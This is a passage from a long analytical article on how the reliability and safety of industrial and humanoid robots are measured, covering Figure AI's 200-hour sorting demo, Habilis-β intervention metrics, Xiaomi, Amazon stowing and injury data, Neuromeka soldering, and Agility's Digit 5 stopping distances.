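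Whether the station ever stopped depends on how long a pause must be to count as a stop. The company reported "no downtime" after 30 hours, according to *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* (Jungco, 2026). But Pain saw the robot miss a package five or six times in a row, raise its arms to its chest, shuffle its feet and start again. Adcock attributes this to a reset that the software triggers when the robot gets stuck or meets a situation too unlike its training, according to Glitchwire's *Figure's F.03 humanoids run 24 hours without a failure*.

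The package count gives a rough limit on the time lost. Money.bg reports 230 packages in the first ten minutes, or 2.6 seconds each. At that speed, the robots would have needed only 181 hours to handle the full total. Resets, handovers and slower spells could account for the other 19 hours. The total rules out a day-long breakdown, but not thousands of pauses of a few seconds each.

An automatic reset is not an intervention, but Pain thought someone off camera nudged packages down the chute with what looked like a broom handle when the robot got stuck. If Pain was right, the run included interventions, even if nobody touched a robot. FindTube's *Tesla Robot RIVAL Livestream*, a video commentary on the first eight hours, notes that packages also stopped arriving during one reset, which might not happen on a real sorting line.

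heise online takes "no failure" to mean that the hardware never broke. That is the most believable version of the claim, and also the hardest to check from outside. Adcock said that a robot with a hardware or software problem can walk off for maintenance and send for a replacement. On the video, such a robot would look much like one going to charge.

### What taking turns hides

Suppose each robot has a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 50 working hours, and another robot replaces it within a minute of a fault. In 200 hours, the station would have about four faults and lose about four minutes of work. Its availability would be 99.97%, despite the robots' low MTBF and the four repairs a technician would have to do.

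Using several robots at one station is sensible, since the warehouse just needs the packages sorted. If charging takes no longer than a turn at the belt, two robots can cover the station and a third is a spare. But the customer then pays for three robots to fill one position, and needs to know how often each one breaks down to budget for repairs.

The number of robots that took part is uncertain. heise online counts three and calls them Bob, Jim and Rose, the names viewers gave them. Humanoid Guide also counts three, but calls them Bob, Frank and Gary. Jungco reports that Rose later joined those three, and CzechCrunch lists all five names. The 200 hours would come to an average of about 67 per robot with three robots, or 40 with five. Figure AI may have brought in more robots to spread the work. It may also have withdrawn some, in which case the reasons matter a good deal in judging reliability.

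### What 200 failure-free hours can prove

Even if the station ran for 200 hours without a failure, under any definition of failure, this would give only a lower limit for the MTBF, as with BoxBot's summer without a recorded failure.

At a constant failure rate of λ per hour, the chance of a clean run of T hours is e^(−λT). The 95% upper limit on λ is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

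e^(−λT) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

The MTBF is 1/λ, so its lower limit is about T/3. For 200 hours, this is 67 hours. (Three robots would also have worked 67 hours each, but only because both sums divide 200 by three.)

A station with an MTBF of 67 hours would fail in about 11% of eight-hour shifts. Figure's station may have a much higher MTBF, but 200 failure-free hours are too few to show it. Demonstrating an MTBF of 2,000 hours, or a year of single shifts, would take about 6,000 failure-free hours, which is 250 days of continuous operation.

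The limit also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. NIST publishes factors for tests in which some failures occurred, and the table applies them to a 200-hour run.

| Failures in 200 hours | Hours divided by failures | 95% lower limit for the MTBF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No estimate | 67 hours |
| 1 | 200 hours | 42 hours |
| 2 | 100 hours | 32 hours |
| 5 | 40 hours | 19 hours |

If one robot left the belt because of a fault that the company did not count, the limit falls from 67 to 42 hours.

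A similar rule works for events that are counted rather than timed. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives it for surgeons who report no complications in a series of operations. After n operations without a complication, the upper limit on the risk of one is 3/n, as long as n is above 30. With four-hour batteries, Figure's robots changed places about 50 times. Even if every handover worked, up to 6% of future ones could fail, which would be about one every three days at six handovers a day.

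### Where the calculation breaks down

These calculations assume a constant failure rate, which a short run can't test. Figure AI could reach 6,000 hours in just over a week by running 30 stations at once. That would meet the formula's requirement, but no robot in the test would have run long enough to wear out its gears.

The robots did accumulate repetitions quickly. If three of them shared the work equally, each handled about 83,000 packages in eight days, almost as many items as Figure 02 loaded in its entire BMW deployment. Small packages strain an arm less than sheet metal does, but the run is still useful evidence that the hands and wrists can survive many repetitions. The evidence would be much better if Figure AI had measured the play in each joint before and after the run and published the difference. NIST recommends tracking gradual degradation because every measurement adds information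 even when nothing fails.

The robots were also a small sample that the manufacturer chose. Money.bg reports that Figure AI had delivered more than 350 units by then, so the three to five robots in the run were about 1% of the total and may not have been typical. They worked indoors at the company's headquarters, on a loop of familiar packages, with its engineers close by. Money.bg also reports that Figure AI had shown the same task in a one-hour video almost a year earlier. A customer's warehouse would have different dust, floors, packages and staff.

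The company extended the run because it was going well, which does less harm to the estimate than one might expect. The lower limit of T/3 is wrong only if the station has already survived for more than three times its true MTBF. The chance of that is 5%, whatever rule the company uses to decide when to stop. Stopping early can even make the limit too cautious. Decision Science News, a blog on decision research, simulated tests for rare defects that ended halfway to the first defect, and nearly all the upper limits on the defect rate were higher than the true rate.

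A bigger problem is that successful runs get more publicity than failed ones. If ten companies whose stations all have an MTBF of 67 hours each try a 200-hour run, there is a 40% chance that at least one finishes without a failure, and that is the run most people will hear about. Adcock announced the stream the day before, so this run was not simply the best of many recordings. But the company does not seem to have said beforehand what would count as a failure, so it could decide afterwards that a flung package or a reset did not.

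### One hour under fixed rules

*Habilis-β* (2026), a paper from the company Tommoro Robotics, by contrast describes a much shorter run with written rules. It introduces a vision-language-action model, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The company tested the model on a humanoid called RB-Y1, which had to pick one object from each of two bins and drop both into an open box passing on a conveyor.

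Each run lasted one hour, and the robot started its next attempt from wherever the last one had left things. An attempt counted as an intervention if the robot failed to finish within the time allowed (a timeout) or the operator stopped it, for example with the emergency stop (an abort). If the robot picked up too many objects, it had to notice and correct the mistake before time ran out. The operator clicked a button to record each intervention, then reset the robot.

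The rules also covered the bins, because objects are harder for a robot to grasp when a bin is nearly empty. Each run began with full bins of more than 100 objects. The operator could shuffle the objects only after five interventions in a row, and could refill the bins only if they were less than 10% full and the robot had just failed three times in a row.

The paper reports two main measures. If N is the number of completed tasks, K the number of interventions and T the length of the run in seconds, they are

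tasks per hour = N / (T/3600)

mean time between interventions = T / K

*Habilis-β* compares the new model with two publicly available ones, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5.

| Model | Training data | Tasks per hour | Mean time between interventions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Separate attempts | 19 | 46 seconds | 19.6% |
| π0.5 | Play and cyclic | 79 | 95 seconds | 67.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Separate attempts | 33 | 54 seconds | 33.0% |
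| GR00T N1.5 | Play and cyclic | 63 | 78 seconds | 57.7% |
| Habilis-β | Play and cyclic | 124 | 137 seconds | 82.7% |

In ordinary training data, each demonstration starts from a prepared scene and stops after a success. For cyclic data, a person operates the robot through the same task repeatedly without a reset, so the model also learns what the bins look like after an untidy attempt. Play data comes from people using the robot to move objects around with no set task, and it includes examples of regrasping and small corrections. Switching to these two kinds of data quadrupled π0.5's output. Much of the difficulty therefore came from training on clean starts, which also make a simulated month different from a real one.

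Even the best model needed help 26 times in an hour. The two companies counted different things, so this doesn't mean it is thousands of times less reliable than Figure 03. Under a strict time limit, a robot that missed a package five or six times and then reset itself would probably have counted as needing help. The many interventions also make the result more informative. By NIST's factors, the true average time between them is roughly 100 to 200 seconds, with 90% confidence, while Figure's run gives only a lower limit on its average.

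The simulated tests in *Habilis-β* show that measuring reliability by the time between interventions can make a faster robot look worse even when it needs slightly less help per completed task. Tommoro made the robot move faster when it was not touching anything. Averaged over three tasks, its output rose from 251 to 573 tasks an hour and its success rate stayed about the same. The time between interventions fell from 72 to 39 seconds because the robot attempted more tasks per hour and so failed more often. But it needed about one intervention for every six completed tasks, instead of one for every five.

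Tommoro's one-hour test is too short to reveal wear or even to empty most batteries. Tommoro was also testing its own model, and the operator who recorded the timeouts presumably knew which model was running. But another laboratory could repeat the test and dispute the result, and Figure AI could have used the same kind of rules for its 200-hour run.

### Xiaomi's success rates

Unlike Figure AI, the electronics and car company Xiaomi published a success rate for its robots. In March 2026, it tried humanoids in its electric-car factory for three hours. TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026) puts the number of robots at two. ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* (2026) reports that they handled self-tapping nuts for both sides of a car at once and succeeded 90.2% of the time, while keeping to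 the line's fastest cycle of 76 seconds.

World Trade Scanner's *Xiaomi Tests Self-Developed Humanoid Robots in Car Production at Barcelona Mobile Congress* defines the rate as successful installations divided by all attempts. Three hours at 76 seconds per cycle come to about 142 cycles, so about 14 must have failed. Xiaomi also said that the robots worked without human intervention. That may be true of the trial itself, but somebody presumably had to deal with the failed installations.

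By July, the success rate had reached 98%, one percentage point below that of human workers. TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reports that the robot also had two new jobs, sorting flexible side panels for the centre console and folding parts bins, with a 90% success rate in each. Chip.pl (2026) calculates that, if the 76-second cycle still applied, the robot would fail in almost eight of the 379 cycles in an eight-hour shift, and a person in fewer than four.

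Cutting the error rate from 9.8% to 2% in four months is fast progress, but it is less clear how close this brings the robot to replacing a worker. According to Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task*, the July announcement omits the cycle time, uptime, level of autonomy, number of parts and robot model. A slower cycle could account for some of the improvement, since it would give the robot more time to retry a bad grasp. Chip.pl adds that the number of interventions, the time taken to clear each error and the frequency of servicing are unknown. The 2% figure counts a jammed nut as one failure whether the robot clears it in five seconds or it stops the line for ten minutes.

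Other companies have begun to publish both a duration and a success rate. Chip.pl reports that AgiBot, another humanoid maker, streamed its G2 robots working on tablet production for more than 64 hours. They performed 64,828 operations with a stated success rate of 99.99%, which would mean six or seven errors. But each tablet needed nearly four operations, several robots shared the work, and AgiBot counts differently from Xiaomi, so the two rates do not show which robot is better.

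## Warehouse stowing and motor soldering judged by finished work

Xiaomi and AgiBot reported what share of their robots' operations succeeded, but not what happened in the rest. Engineers at Amazon and at the South Korean robot maker Neuromeka have published more detail. Amazon had people check the result of 100,000 attempts to put an item on a shelf, and Neuromeka put its robot's soldered motors through the factory's usual tests. Both companies were judging their own machines, but they separated the failures by kind, so readers can work out roughly how serious each kind is.

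### Packing items into fabric bins

Amazon's warehouses keep goods in pods, which are four-sided fabric bookcases divided into bins. Mobile robots carry the pods to stations where workers fill them. Workers do this job, called stowing, more than 14 billion times a year. In *Stow* (2025), Hudson, Hooks and colleagues describe a robot that had stowed over 500,000 items in a large warehouse.

Stowing is hard to automate because one warehouse may hold more than a million different products, and the robot has only approximate weights and sizes for them. The bins are also crowded, and the elastic bands across the front that stop items falling out when the pod moves partly hide the contents from the cameras.

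A worker first removes damaged goods and anything the robot can't handle, such as liquids, and puts the rest on a conveyor. Each robot has a rack of up to 32 items to choose from. When a pod arrives, cameras photograph it and software estimates how much room the robot could make in each bin. The software then picks an item, a bin and a way to insert the item.

One device pulls the elastic bands aside while the robot's arm holds the item between two paddles with built-in conveyor belts. If the bin is too full, the arm slides in a thin aluminium plank and pushes the contents to one side. Force sensors and the arm's position show how much room this has made. If there isn't enough, the robot sends the item back to the rack. Otherwise the belts feed it into the bin.

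| Outcome | Attempts | Share | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stowed correctly | 85,859 | 85.86% | |
| Unproductive, item kept safely | 9,311 | 9.31% | No gap for the plank, or less room than predicted |
| Item fell to the floor | 3,767 | 3.77% | Bands in the way, or a bad insertion that the robot did not detect |
| Other defect | 819 | 0.82% | Item sticking out, or bands not closed properly |
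| Damage | 244 | 0.24% | Falls, bent book pages, crushed boxes |

About 80% of the attempts used space that was already free, and 91% of those succeeded. When the robot had to make room with the plank, only 67% succeeded and 24% were unproductive. Often an item stood against the bin wall and the plank could not fit beside it. In other cases the contents jammed or were too heavy to push. Estimates from the cameras alone were 3.6 cm too low on average. Estimates that also used touch data from an earlier push were almost right on average, but individual ones were often wrong by 3 cm or more.

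Some unproductive cycles are deliberate. Sending a half-filled pod away also takes time, so the software attempts some stows despite a predicted risk of failure. Hudson and colleagues aim to reduce these cycles to about 3% of attempts and do not expect to eliminate them.

The elastic bands were the leading cause of falls. They failed to open completely on 4.8% of attempts, and these attempts produced 19% of the falls. So about 15% of them ended with an item on the floor, compared with about 3% of the other attempts. A caught band can fling an item back out. Thin and soft items also fell because the force sensors could not detect the problem. A soft toy in a plastic bag, for example, caught on the edge of a bin, bent downwards and slid out.

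Falls caused more than a quarter of the damage. Another 14% was to books, whose pages can fold back against a neighbouring item as they go in. Crushed boxes made up 10%. The gripper crushed them because it squeezed every item with the same force of 80 newtons, roughly the weight of an 8 kg object. A gentler grip on light boxes would probably prevent most of this crushing. Books are harder to protect, since even a tiny overlap can bend a page.

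### What each failure costs

The robot fails one attempt in seven, but in two-thirds of those failures it still has the item, undamaged, and can try again. To illustrate how much this matters, suppose an unproductive cycle wastes two cents of robot time, retrieving a fallen item takes 50 cents of a worker's time, and replacing a damaged item costs $15. These prices are invented, and the table leaves out the "other" defects.

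| Outcome | Number in 100,000 attempts | Assumed cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unproductive cycle | 9,311 | $0.02 | $186 |
| Item on the floor | 3,767 | $0.50 | $1,884 |
| Damage | 244 | $15 | $3,660 |

Damage accounts for less than 2% of these failures but 64% of their cost. Halving the number of unproductive cycles would raise the success rate by almost five percentage points and save Amazon $93, while halving the damage would raise it by only 0.12 points but save $1,830. A team that worked only to improve the success rate would therefore prioritize unproductive cycles, even though reducing damage would save more money.

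The ranking depends on the prices. Unproductive cycles took about 19 seconds each and together made up 15% of the robot's total handling time. That time is worth much more if the rest of the warehouse is waiting for the robot. Even so, each unproductive cycle would have to cost 39 cents for their total cost to match that of the damage.

Prices like these can also help determine when the robot should give up. When the bands are in the way, it currently tries to insert the item anyway, because this takes only one to four more seconds and works 60% of the time. At the assumed prices, the robot should stop instead, because the 15% risk of a fall costs 7.5 cents per attempt, while a 60% chance of avoiding a wasted two-cent cycle is worth little more than one cent. Hudson and colleagues reach the same conclusion without using prices, and are developing a model that predicts when to abort.

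In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, against 243 for people working on the same floor. At that speed and with the failure rates above, each robot would drop about ten items an hour and damage one about every hour and a half. Each is meant to run for more than 20 hours a day. Hudson and colleagues consider the speed good enough for wider use but say that defects must fall first. They do not report how often the robots jammed or broke down, so their detailed results on task errors provide very little information about hardware failures.

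### A soldering cell that learns only where parts vary

Neuromeka makes electric motors at a factory in Pohang, South Korea. Most of the line was already automatic, but a worker still had to push three power cables into holes in each motor's circuit board and solder them. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that took over this job. The cables bend, the motors arrive facing different directions, and the gap between cable and hole is only 0.3 to 0.6 mm.

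Conventional industrial robots move through positions that an engineer has taught them. This is precise and easy to check, but it fails if a cable is bent differently from the last one. A learned policy can react to the bend, but its actions are harder to predict. Kim and colleagues therefore combined the two. A fixed task scheduler decides which step comes next, and taught motions handle everything that is the same each time. Learned controllers take over only to pick up the motor, insert a cable and bring the soldering iron to the joint.

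To pick up a motor, the robot takes a picture with a camera on its wrist, and a neural network uses the picture to predict how far the gripper is from the right position. The robot moves, takes another picture and repeats this until the remaining correction is less than half a centimetre and half a degree. It then lowers the gripper to a fixed height, which needs no learning because the table is always in the same place.

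The insertion controller learned from 185 demonstrations, less than 20 minutes of data, by people operating the robot remotely. The controller receives the position of the target hole and small pictures of the area around the hole. This keeps already soldered cables from interfering and lets one controller work for all three holes. With each movement, the controller also estimates the probability that the cable is fully inserted. Once that probability is high enough, the scheduler moves on to soldering.

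In separate tests, each of these controllers succeeded in more than 99% of 150 trials per task. They did better than a policy trained on whole images, a fine-tuned version of π0.5 (one of the general models in the *Habilis-β* test), and rule-based programs that used the same cameras. Every method had roughly the same small amount of data, which favours a design made for this one task. A general model might do as well with more demonstrations. That may not matter to a factory that wants to automate one station, but the factory has to pay engineers to break each new job into steps, and Neuromeka's system took a year to develop.

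The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, on the real robot. The trials repeatedly damaged soldering iron tips and cables, which is a practical reason not to let a factory robot experiment during production.

Cameras were not enough for insertion because a cable stuck on the rim of a hole looks almost the same in a low-resolution picture as one that has gone in. Kim and colleagues put a load cell, which measures force, under the motor. When a cable jams and the robot keeps pushing, the force rises. The robot then lifts the cable by a random distance between 2.5 and 4 mm and tries again. The random distance probably helps because an identical second attempt could jam in the same way.

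### Two bad joints in five hours

The robot worked on the live production line for 5 hours and 10 minutes and produced 108 motors. It carried out 324 insertion-and-soldering operations, of which 322 (99.4%) succeeded. A cycle took 159 seconds on average, compared with 141 seconds for experienced workers.

The 159 seconds exclude time when the robot slowed down or made a protective stop because somebody was near. Over the whole run of 108 motors, the robot averaged 172 seconds each, or about 167 motors in an eight-hour shift. A worker who takes 141 seconds per motor and a ten-minute break every hour, as in Neuromeka's schedule, would finish about 170. The robot is therefore about as productive as one person. The company gains because that person now visits the robot only every 12 to 15 minutes and can do other work in between. Kim and colleagues estimate that this would nearly double the output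 of this stage but raise the output of the whole line by only about 5%.

The run stopped three times, once because solder jammed in its feeder and twice because the operator forgot to load cables. Kim and colleagues exclude these stoppages from the 5 hours and 10 minutes. Based on the recovery times, they lasted about six minutes in total, so they hardly affect output, but a person had to resolve each one.

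Both failed operations had the same cause. The tip of the cable landed on the edge of the hole, and the robot pressed down until the cable bent and snapped in. The cable and gripper vibrated, and for a moment the cable was fully inserted, so the success detector registered the insertion as complete and the scheduler stopped it. When the vibration died down, the cable was only partly in, and it later came loose. The load cell did not prevent this, presumably because the force stayed below its limit until the cable snapped in.

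The detector had learned from the last 0.4 seconds of each demonstration, when the cable was in place, but it had no rule that the cable must stay there. Kim and colleagues later changed the software so that the success signal must last half a second, and in tests this caught every premature stop they provoked. A new check for failed solder joints caught only 78% of them, so people still have to inspect the motors.

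An operator found both bad joints during routine inspection and repaired each in about 47 seconds, so the failures did little harm. The same mistake by the robot would have been far more serious if a motor with a loose cable had already reached a customer.

The 99.4% pass rate in the paper's abstract is per joint, although the abstract presents it as a rate for finished products. Both bad joints were on black cables, and each motor has only one black cable, so two of the 108 motors were faulty and 98.1% were right without repair. This is still impressive, since each motor needs one successful pickup, three insertions and three solderings. If these seven steps are independent and equally reliable, each must have succeeded about 99.7% of the time.

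Kim and colleagues also asked 50 people to choose the two best-looking sets of solder joints from six motors, without telling them which were the robot's. The robot's joints got 78% of the votes. But the robot had soldered only two of the six motors, so the result mainly shows that those two looked good.

If the operations are independent, the 95% confidence interval is 97.8% to 99.9% per operation, or 93.5% to 99.8% per motor. The run was too short to reveal rare faults. If the cell damaged parts as often as Amazon's robot does, in 0.24% of attempts, it would still have a 46% chance of completing 324 operations without damage.

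The run is even weaker evidence of endurance. If the feeder jam counts as the only hardware failure, the method used for Figure 03's run gives a lower limit of about 1.1 hours for the mean time between failures (MTBF), though the true figure may be much higher. The run lasted 18,600 seconds, which is shorter than the roughly 20,000 seconds after which the Mahjong robot's hardware errors became more frequent. Soldering tips also degrade, but none did during the run. The results are good evidence that a hybrid robot can do this job for most of a shift in its maker's own factory. A much longer trial that counts all stoppages would be needed to show that it can do so for months.

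### More strains, fewer serious injuries

Checks on finished work do not measure harm to people working beside the robots. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, compared injuries at Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones. Severe injuries, such as broken bones, keep a person off work, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025). Non-severe injuries, such as strains and sprains, often lead to lighter duties but no missed work.

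The study drew partly on records from more than 150 warehouses for 2016 to 2019, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026). An earlier version of *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood, 2023) lists the method as difference-in-differences-in-differences. The simpler form, difference-in-differences, compares the change at robotic sites with the change at other sites over the same period. This removes permanent differences between the sites and trends that affect them all. A third comparison, for instance between busy and ordinary periods, can remove some influences that the simpler form misses. Unlike a randomised experiment, it still can't rule out every other explanation.

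The researchers attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to the pace of work. Workers in an ordinary warehouse walk between shelves to collect items, but where robots bring the shelves to them, they stand in one place and repeat the same few movements. This reduces lifting and walking, and so the risk of a bad fall, but it also leaves less rest between picks. The rise in non-severe injuries was especially large in busy periods such as Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale.

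Online posts by Amazon workers fit this explanation. People at robotic sites described the job as less exhausting, but some had to pick two to three times as many items as colleagues elsewhere. Pickers told the Center for Investigative Reporting, a journalism organisation, that their targets had risen from 100 to 400 items an hour, according to Up News Info's *Amazon warehouse robots 'increase staff injuries'* (2020). Neither group of workers is a representative sample. Better evidence comes from a US Senate committee, which found that Amazon's researchers had linked speed to injury and recommended a slower pace. Engadget's *Amazon ignored internal studies on injuries, Senate investigation claims* also reports that Amazon called the documents, from 2020 and 2021, out of date.

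A helpful robot can lead to more injuries. If it makes each pick 40% less likely to cause a strain, but the worker makes three times as many picks per hour, strains per hour rise by 80%. (These numbers are invented and are not the study's model.) The hazard comes from how the workplace combines robots, people and targets, so it can arise even if the robot never hits anyone or breaks down. Fewer stoppages might even make the strain worse by giving the worker fewer pauses.

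The study's two percentages do not show whether injuries rose overall. If about a third of the injuries at an ordinary site are non-severe, the two changes cancel out. If the share is higher, the total rises. This partly explains why other figures seem to conflict:

- The Center for Investigative Reporting found about 50% more "serious" injuries at the most common type of robotic site. It counted injuries that led only to restricted duties as serious, while Burtch and colleagues would count many of them as non-severe.
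- Senator Bernie Sanders cited internal Amazon data showing a 28% higher injury rate at robotic sites, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026).
- Amazon reported the opposite for 2022. Its recordable injuries, which are those that need more than first aid, were 15% less frequent at robotic sites, and injuries that caused lost time were 18% less frequent.

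Amazon's lower rate of lost-time injuries agrees with the study's finding on severe injuries. Its lower rate of recordable injuries is harder to reconcile with the study's 77% rise in non-severe injuries. Conditions may have improved between 2019 and 2022, or the sites may have differed in ways that a simple comparison of averages misses.

According to iProUP's *Amazon amplía su flota de robots y crecen las dudas*, Amazon objects that its critics rely on old data. The company says its worldwide rate of recordable injuries fell by 43% between 2019 and 2025, and its rate of lost-time injuries by 70%. This is real progress if Amazon recorded injuries the same way throughout. But the figures cover all its sites together, so they do not show whether robots helped. They also imply that injuries without lost time make up a growing share of those that remain. In the study, this kind of injury increased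 at robotic sites. Amazon says strains and sprains still make up more than half of its recordable injuries.

The objection about age is fair, because most of Amazon's robotic arms came after 2019. Robin, which lifts packages, went into trials in 2021, and Vulcan, which has a sense of touch, started work in 2025. Amazon says that such machines reduce lifting and awkward reaching. The 40% and 77% therefore describe an earlier generation of robotic warehouses and may be wrong for today's. Reporting habits could also have affected both figures. Amazon says it encourages people to report even minor injuries, and if robotic sites did so more than others, part of the 77% could come from that difference in reporting.

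However, robots could easily remain linked to the pace of work after those machines are gone. Hudson and colleagues estimate that if their stowing robot filled only the top rows of each pod, workers would no longer need stepladders and would stow 4.5% faster. That would remove the risk of falling from a stepladder, but each worker would repeat the same movements more often, though at a comfortable height. Amazon could leave the hourly target unchanged and rotate people between jobs, or raise the target and risk more strains.

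## Agility's Digit and the safety of legged robots near people

A robot that walks among workers can hurt them by bumping into them or falling on them. Agility Robotics, an Oregon company whose early customers included Amazon, has two-legged Digit robots working at nine customer sites. The robots have run for more than 65,000 hours in total, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), but every model so far has had to stay behind physical barriers.

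Digit's 65,000 hours of runtime are 52 times what Figure AI reported from BMW, but they come without a count of falls, stops or injuries. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) gives an availability of 98–100%, which measures reliability, not safety. At a factory of the car-parts maker Schaeffler, Digit carried 11 kg baskets from a press to a conveyor behind a plexiglass wall and had no means of detecting a person. The 65,000 hours are therefore decent evidence that the barriers work, but they show very little about what Digit does when somebody walks up to it.

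### Digit 5 and the evidence for it

On 15 September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers. The robot is 1.81 m tall, weighs 129 kg and can repeatedly lift 22.7 kg, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. An early Digit weighed 45 kg, according to New Equipment Digest's *Digit*.

Clubic's *Agility dévoile Digit 5, un robot humanoïde* describes three parts of the safety design. Several sensors and Agility's own algorithms detect people nearby, and the robot then avoids them, stops or sits down. Lights and sounds signal its next movement. An independent safety controller triggers the response if someone comes dangerously close.

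Agility calls this "cooperative safety". Its chief executive says in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that it is a hard problem "but we have solved it". That claim is premature, because techAU's launch report gives no detection rate, stopping time or stopping distance, and notes that Digit 5 still has to pass certification. Agility expects the first customers to get the robot in the first half of 2027.

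The independent evidence comes from robots older than Digit 5. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* reports that Digit passed a field evaluation at an online retailer's warehouse. A laboratory recognised by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, did the evaluation, and such evaluations cover mechanical, electric-shock and interaction hazards. Agility says the evaluation applies only to that site, but it also calls Digit "regulatory-approved". This is an overstatement, because OSHA recognises the laboratories and does not approve robots. A barrier separated the robots from people, so the result is not evidence that Digit 5 can detect people.

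Agility has a strong commercial reason to remove the barriers. It is going public after a 2025 operating loss of $140 million on revenue of about $1.8 million. Its chief business officer told Claims Journal that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass enclosure. Its co-founder Shelton (2026) testified to the US Senate that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data", but Agility has so far published more of the argument for Digit 5 than of the supporting data.

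### Why cutting the power may not help

When someone presses the emergency stop on an industrial arm bolted to the floor, the controller can cut power to the motors while brakes hold the joints in place. A standing humanoid needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting their power can make a 129 kg robot fall.

By a rough calculation, if Digit 5 toppled like a rigid pole from a lean of five degrees, it would reach the floor in about 1.3 seconds, and its head would land at about 7 metres per second. Someone beside it who took half a second to react would have about 0.8 seconds to get 1.8 metres away. A real robot would bend at the joints and might fall more slowly or more sideways, but it could also be holding a heavy box.

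Engineers distinguish three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power at once. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered while the machine comes to a controlled halt, and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop leaves the power on after the halt.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains that the third-generation Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller. An ordinary machine should stop if it loses contact with its safety controller, because the missing message might have been an order to stop. But Digit has to balance, and it fell when it lost contact, so applying this rule created a new hazard.

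Agility later moved the safety controller into the robot and gave Digit a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors now stay powered until the robot has stopped gently without falling over. The robot stops the same way if it loses the connection.

This fixes the communication problem but leaves a harder one, because the safety controller relies on the robot's balancing software to carry out the stop. Agility says the safety controller steps in if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision, but *Built for the Real World* does not explain what would keep Digit upright if the bug were in the balancing software.

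### From detecting a person to sitting down

Suppose a Digit is walking down an aisle when somebody comes towards it. A complete stop has five steps:

1. The sensors record the scene, and software recognises a person and estimates the distance.
2. The safety controller compares that distance with a limit and orders a stop.
3. The robot may have one foot in the air, so it cannot simply freeze. It has to put that foot down where it can take the robot's weight, then use another step or two to lose speed.
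4. From a standstill on both feet, it lowers itself into a seated posture that it can hold without power.
5. The safety controller cuts the power to the motors. It should not restore the power just because the detector has lost sight of the person, who may be crouching behind the robot.

The distance needed depends on how far the person and the robot move during these steps. Standards for placing safeguards commonly use a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. New Equipment Digest gives 1.5 metres per second as the early Digit's top speed. The other values are invented. Detection and reaction take 0.3 seconds, the robot needs one second to stop from full speed, and sitting down takes 1.5 seconds. The second column is for a robot that moves at 0.3 metres per second and stops in 0.2 seconds.

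| Part of the distance | Robot at 1.5 m/s | Robot at 0.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement during detection and reaction | 0.48 m | 0.48 m |
| Robot's movement during detection and reaction | 0.45 m | 0.09 m |
| Person's movement while the robot stops | 1.60 m | 0.32 m |
| Robot's movement while it stops | 0.75 m | 0.03 m |
| Allowance for measurement error | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| **Needed for a standstill before contact** | **3.48 m** | **1.12 m** |
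| Person's movement while the robot sits down | 2.40 m | 2.40 m |
| Room for a fall | 1.80 m | 1.80 m |
| **Needed to stay out of reach of a fall until the robot is seated** | **7.68 m** | **5.32 m** |

Slowing the robot down cuts the distance needed for a standstill by two-thirds, but it cuts the full distance by less than a third, because the full distance also depends on the robot's height and how long it takes to sit down, which don't change with speed. To shorten the full distance much further, Agility would have to make the robot sit down faster or make a fall very unlikely.

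The 7.68 m distance is longer than the long side of the 10-by-20-foot (about 3 by 6 m) enclosures that Agility wants to eliminate. In a busy aisle, Digit would spend much of the day sitting if it sat down whenever anyone came that close. Agility seems to plan a graded response, since Digit 5 can also stop or walk around people. Standing still under power while somebody passes takes far less room, but the person's safety then depends on the balancing software while they are within 1.8 m.

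The robot's own sensors also cannot give 7 m of warning when somebody steps out from behind a rack 2 m away. Agility has therefore partnered with FORT Robotics, which makes safety controls, to add sensing from outside the robot. The partnership also provides a handheld stop button, according to *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026). The button is useful if a supervisor sees trouble developing, but it is a poor defence against a fall that takes 1.3 seconds.

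### How engineers assess and reduce the risk

Conventional robot safety starts with a risk assessment. A team lists every task done near the robot, including cleaning and repair, and the hazards of each. It then rates each hazard by how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way.

The team first tries to remove the hazard by design, for example with a lighter arm or a lower top speed. It then adds safeguards such as fences and scanners, and uses warnings and training for the risk that remains. Warnings come last because they work only if people notice and obey them, so Digit 5's lights and sounds can't make up for the robot stopping too late.

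The ratings also determine how reliable each safety function has to be. The international standard ISO 13849 defines five performance levels for these functions, from a to e. A fall by Digit can cause a serious injury. If Digit works behind a barrier, people are rarely exposed to that risk, and the standard requires level c or d. On an open floor people are exposed all day, so it requires level d, or level e if they would have little chance of getting away.

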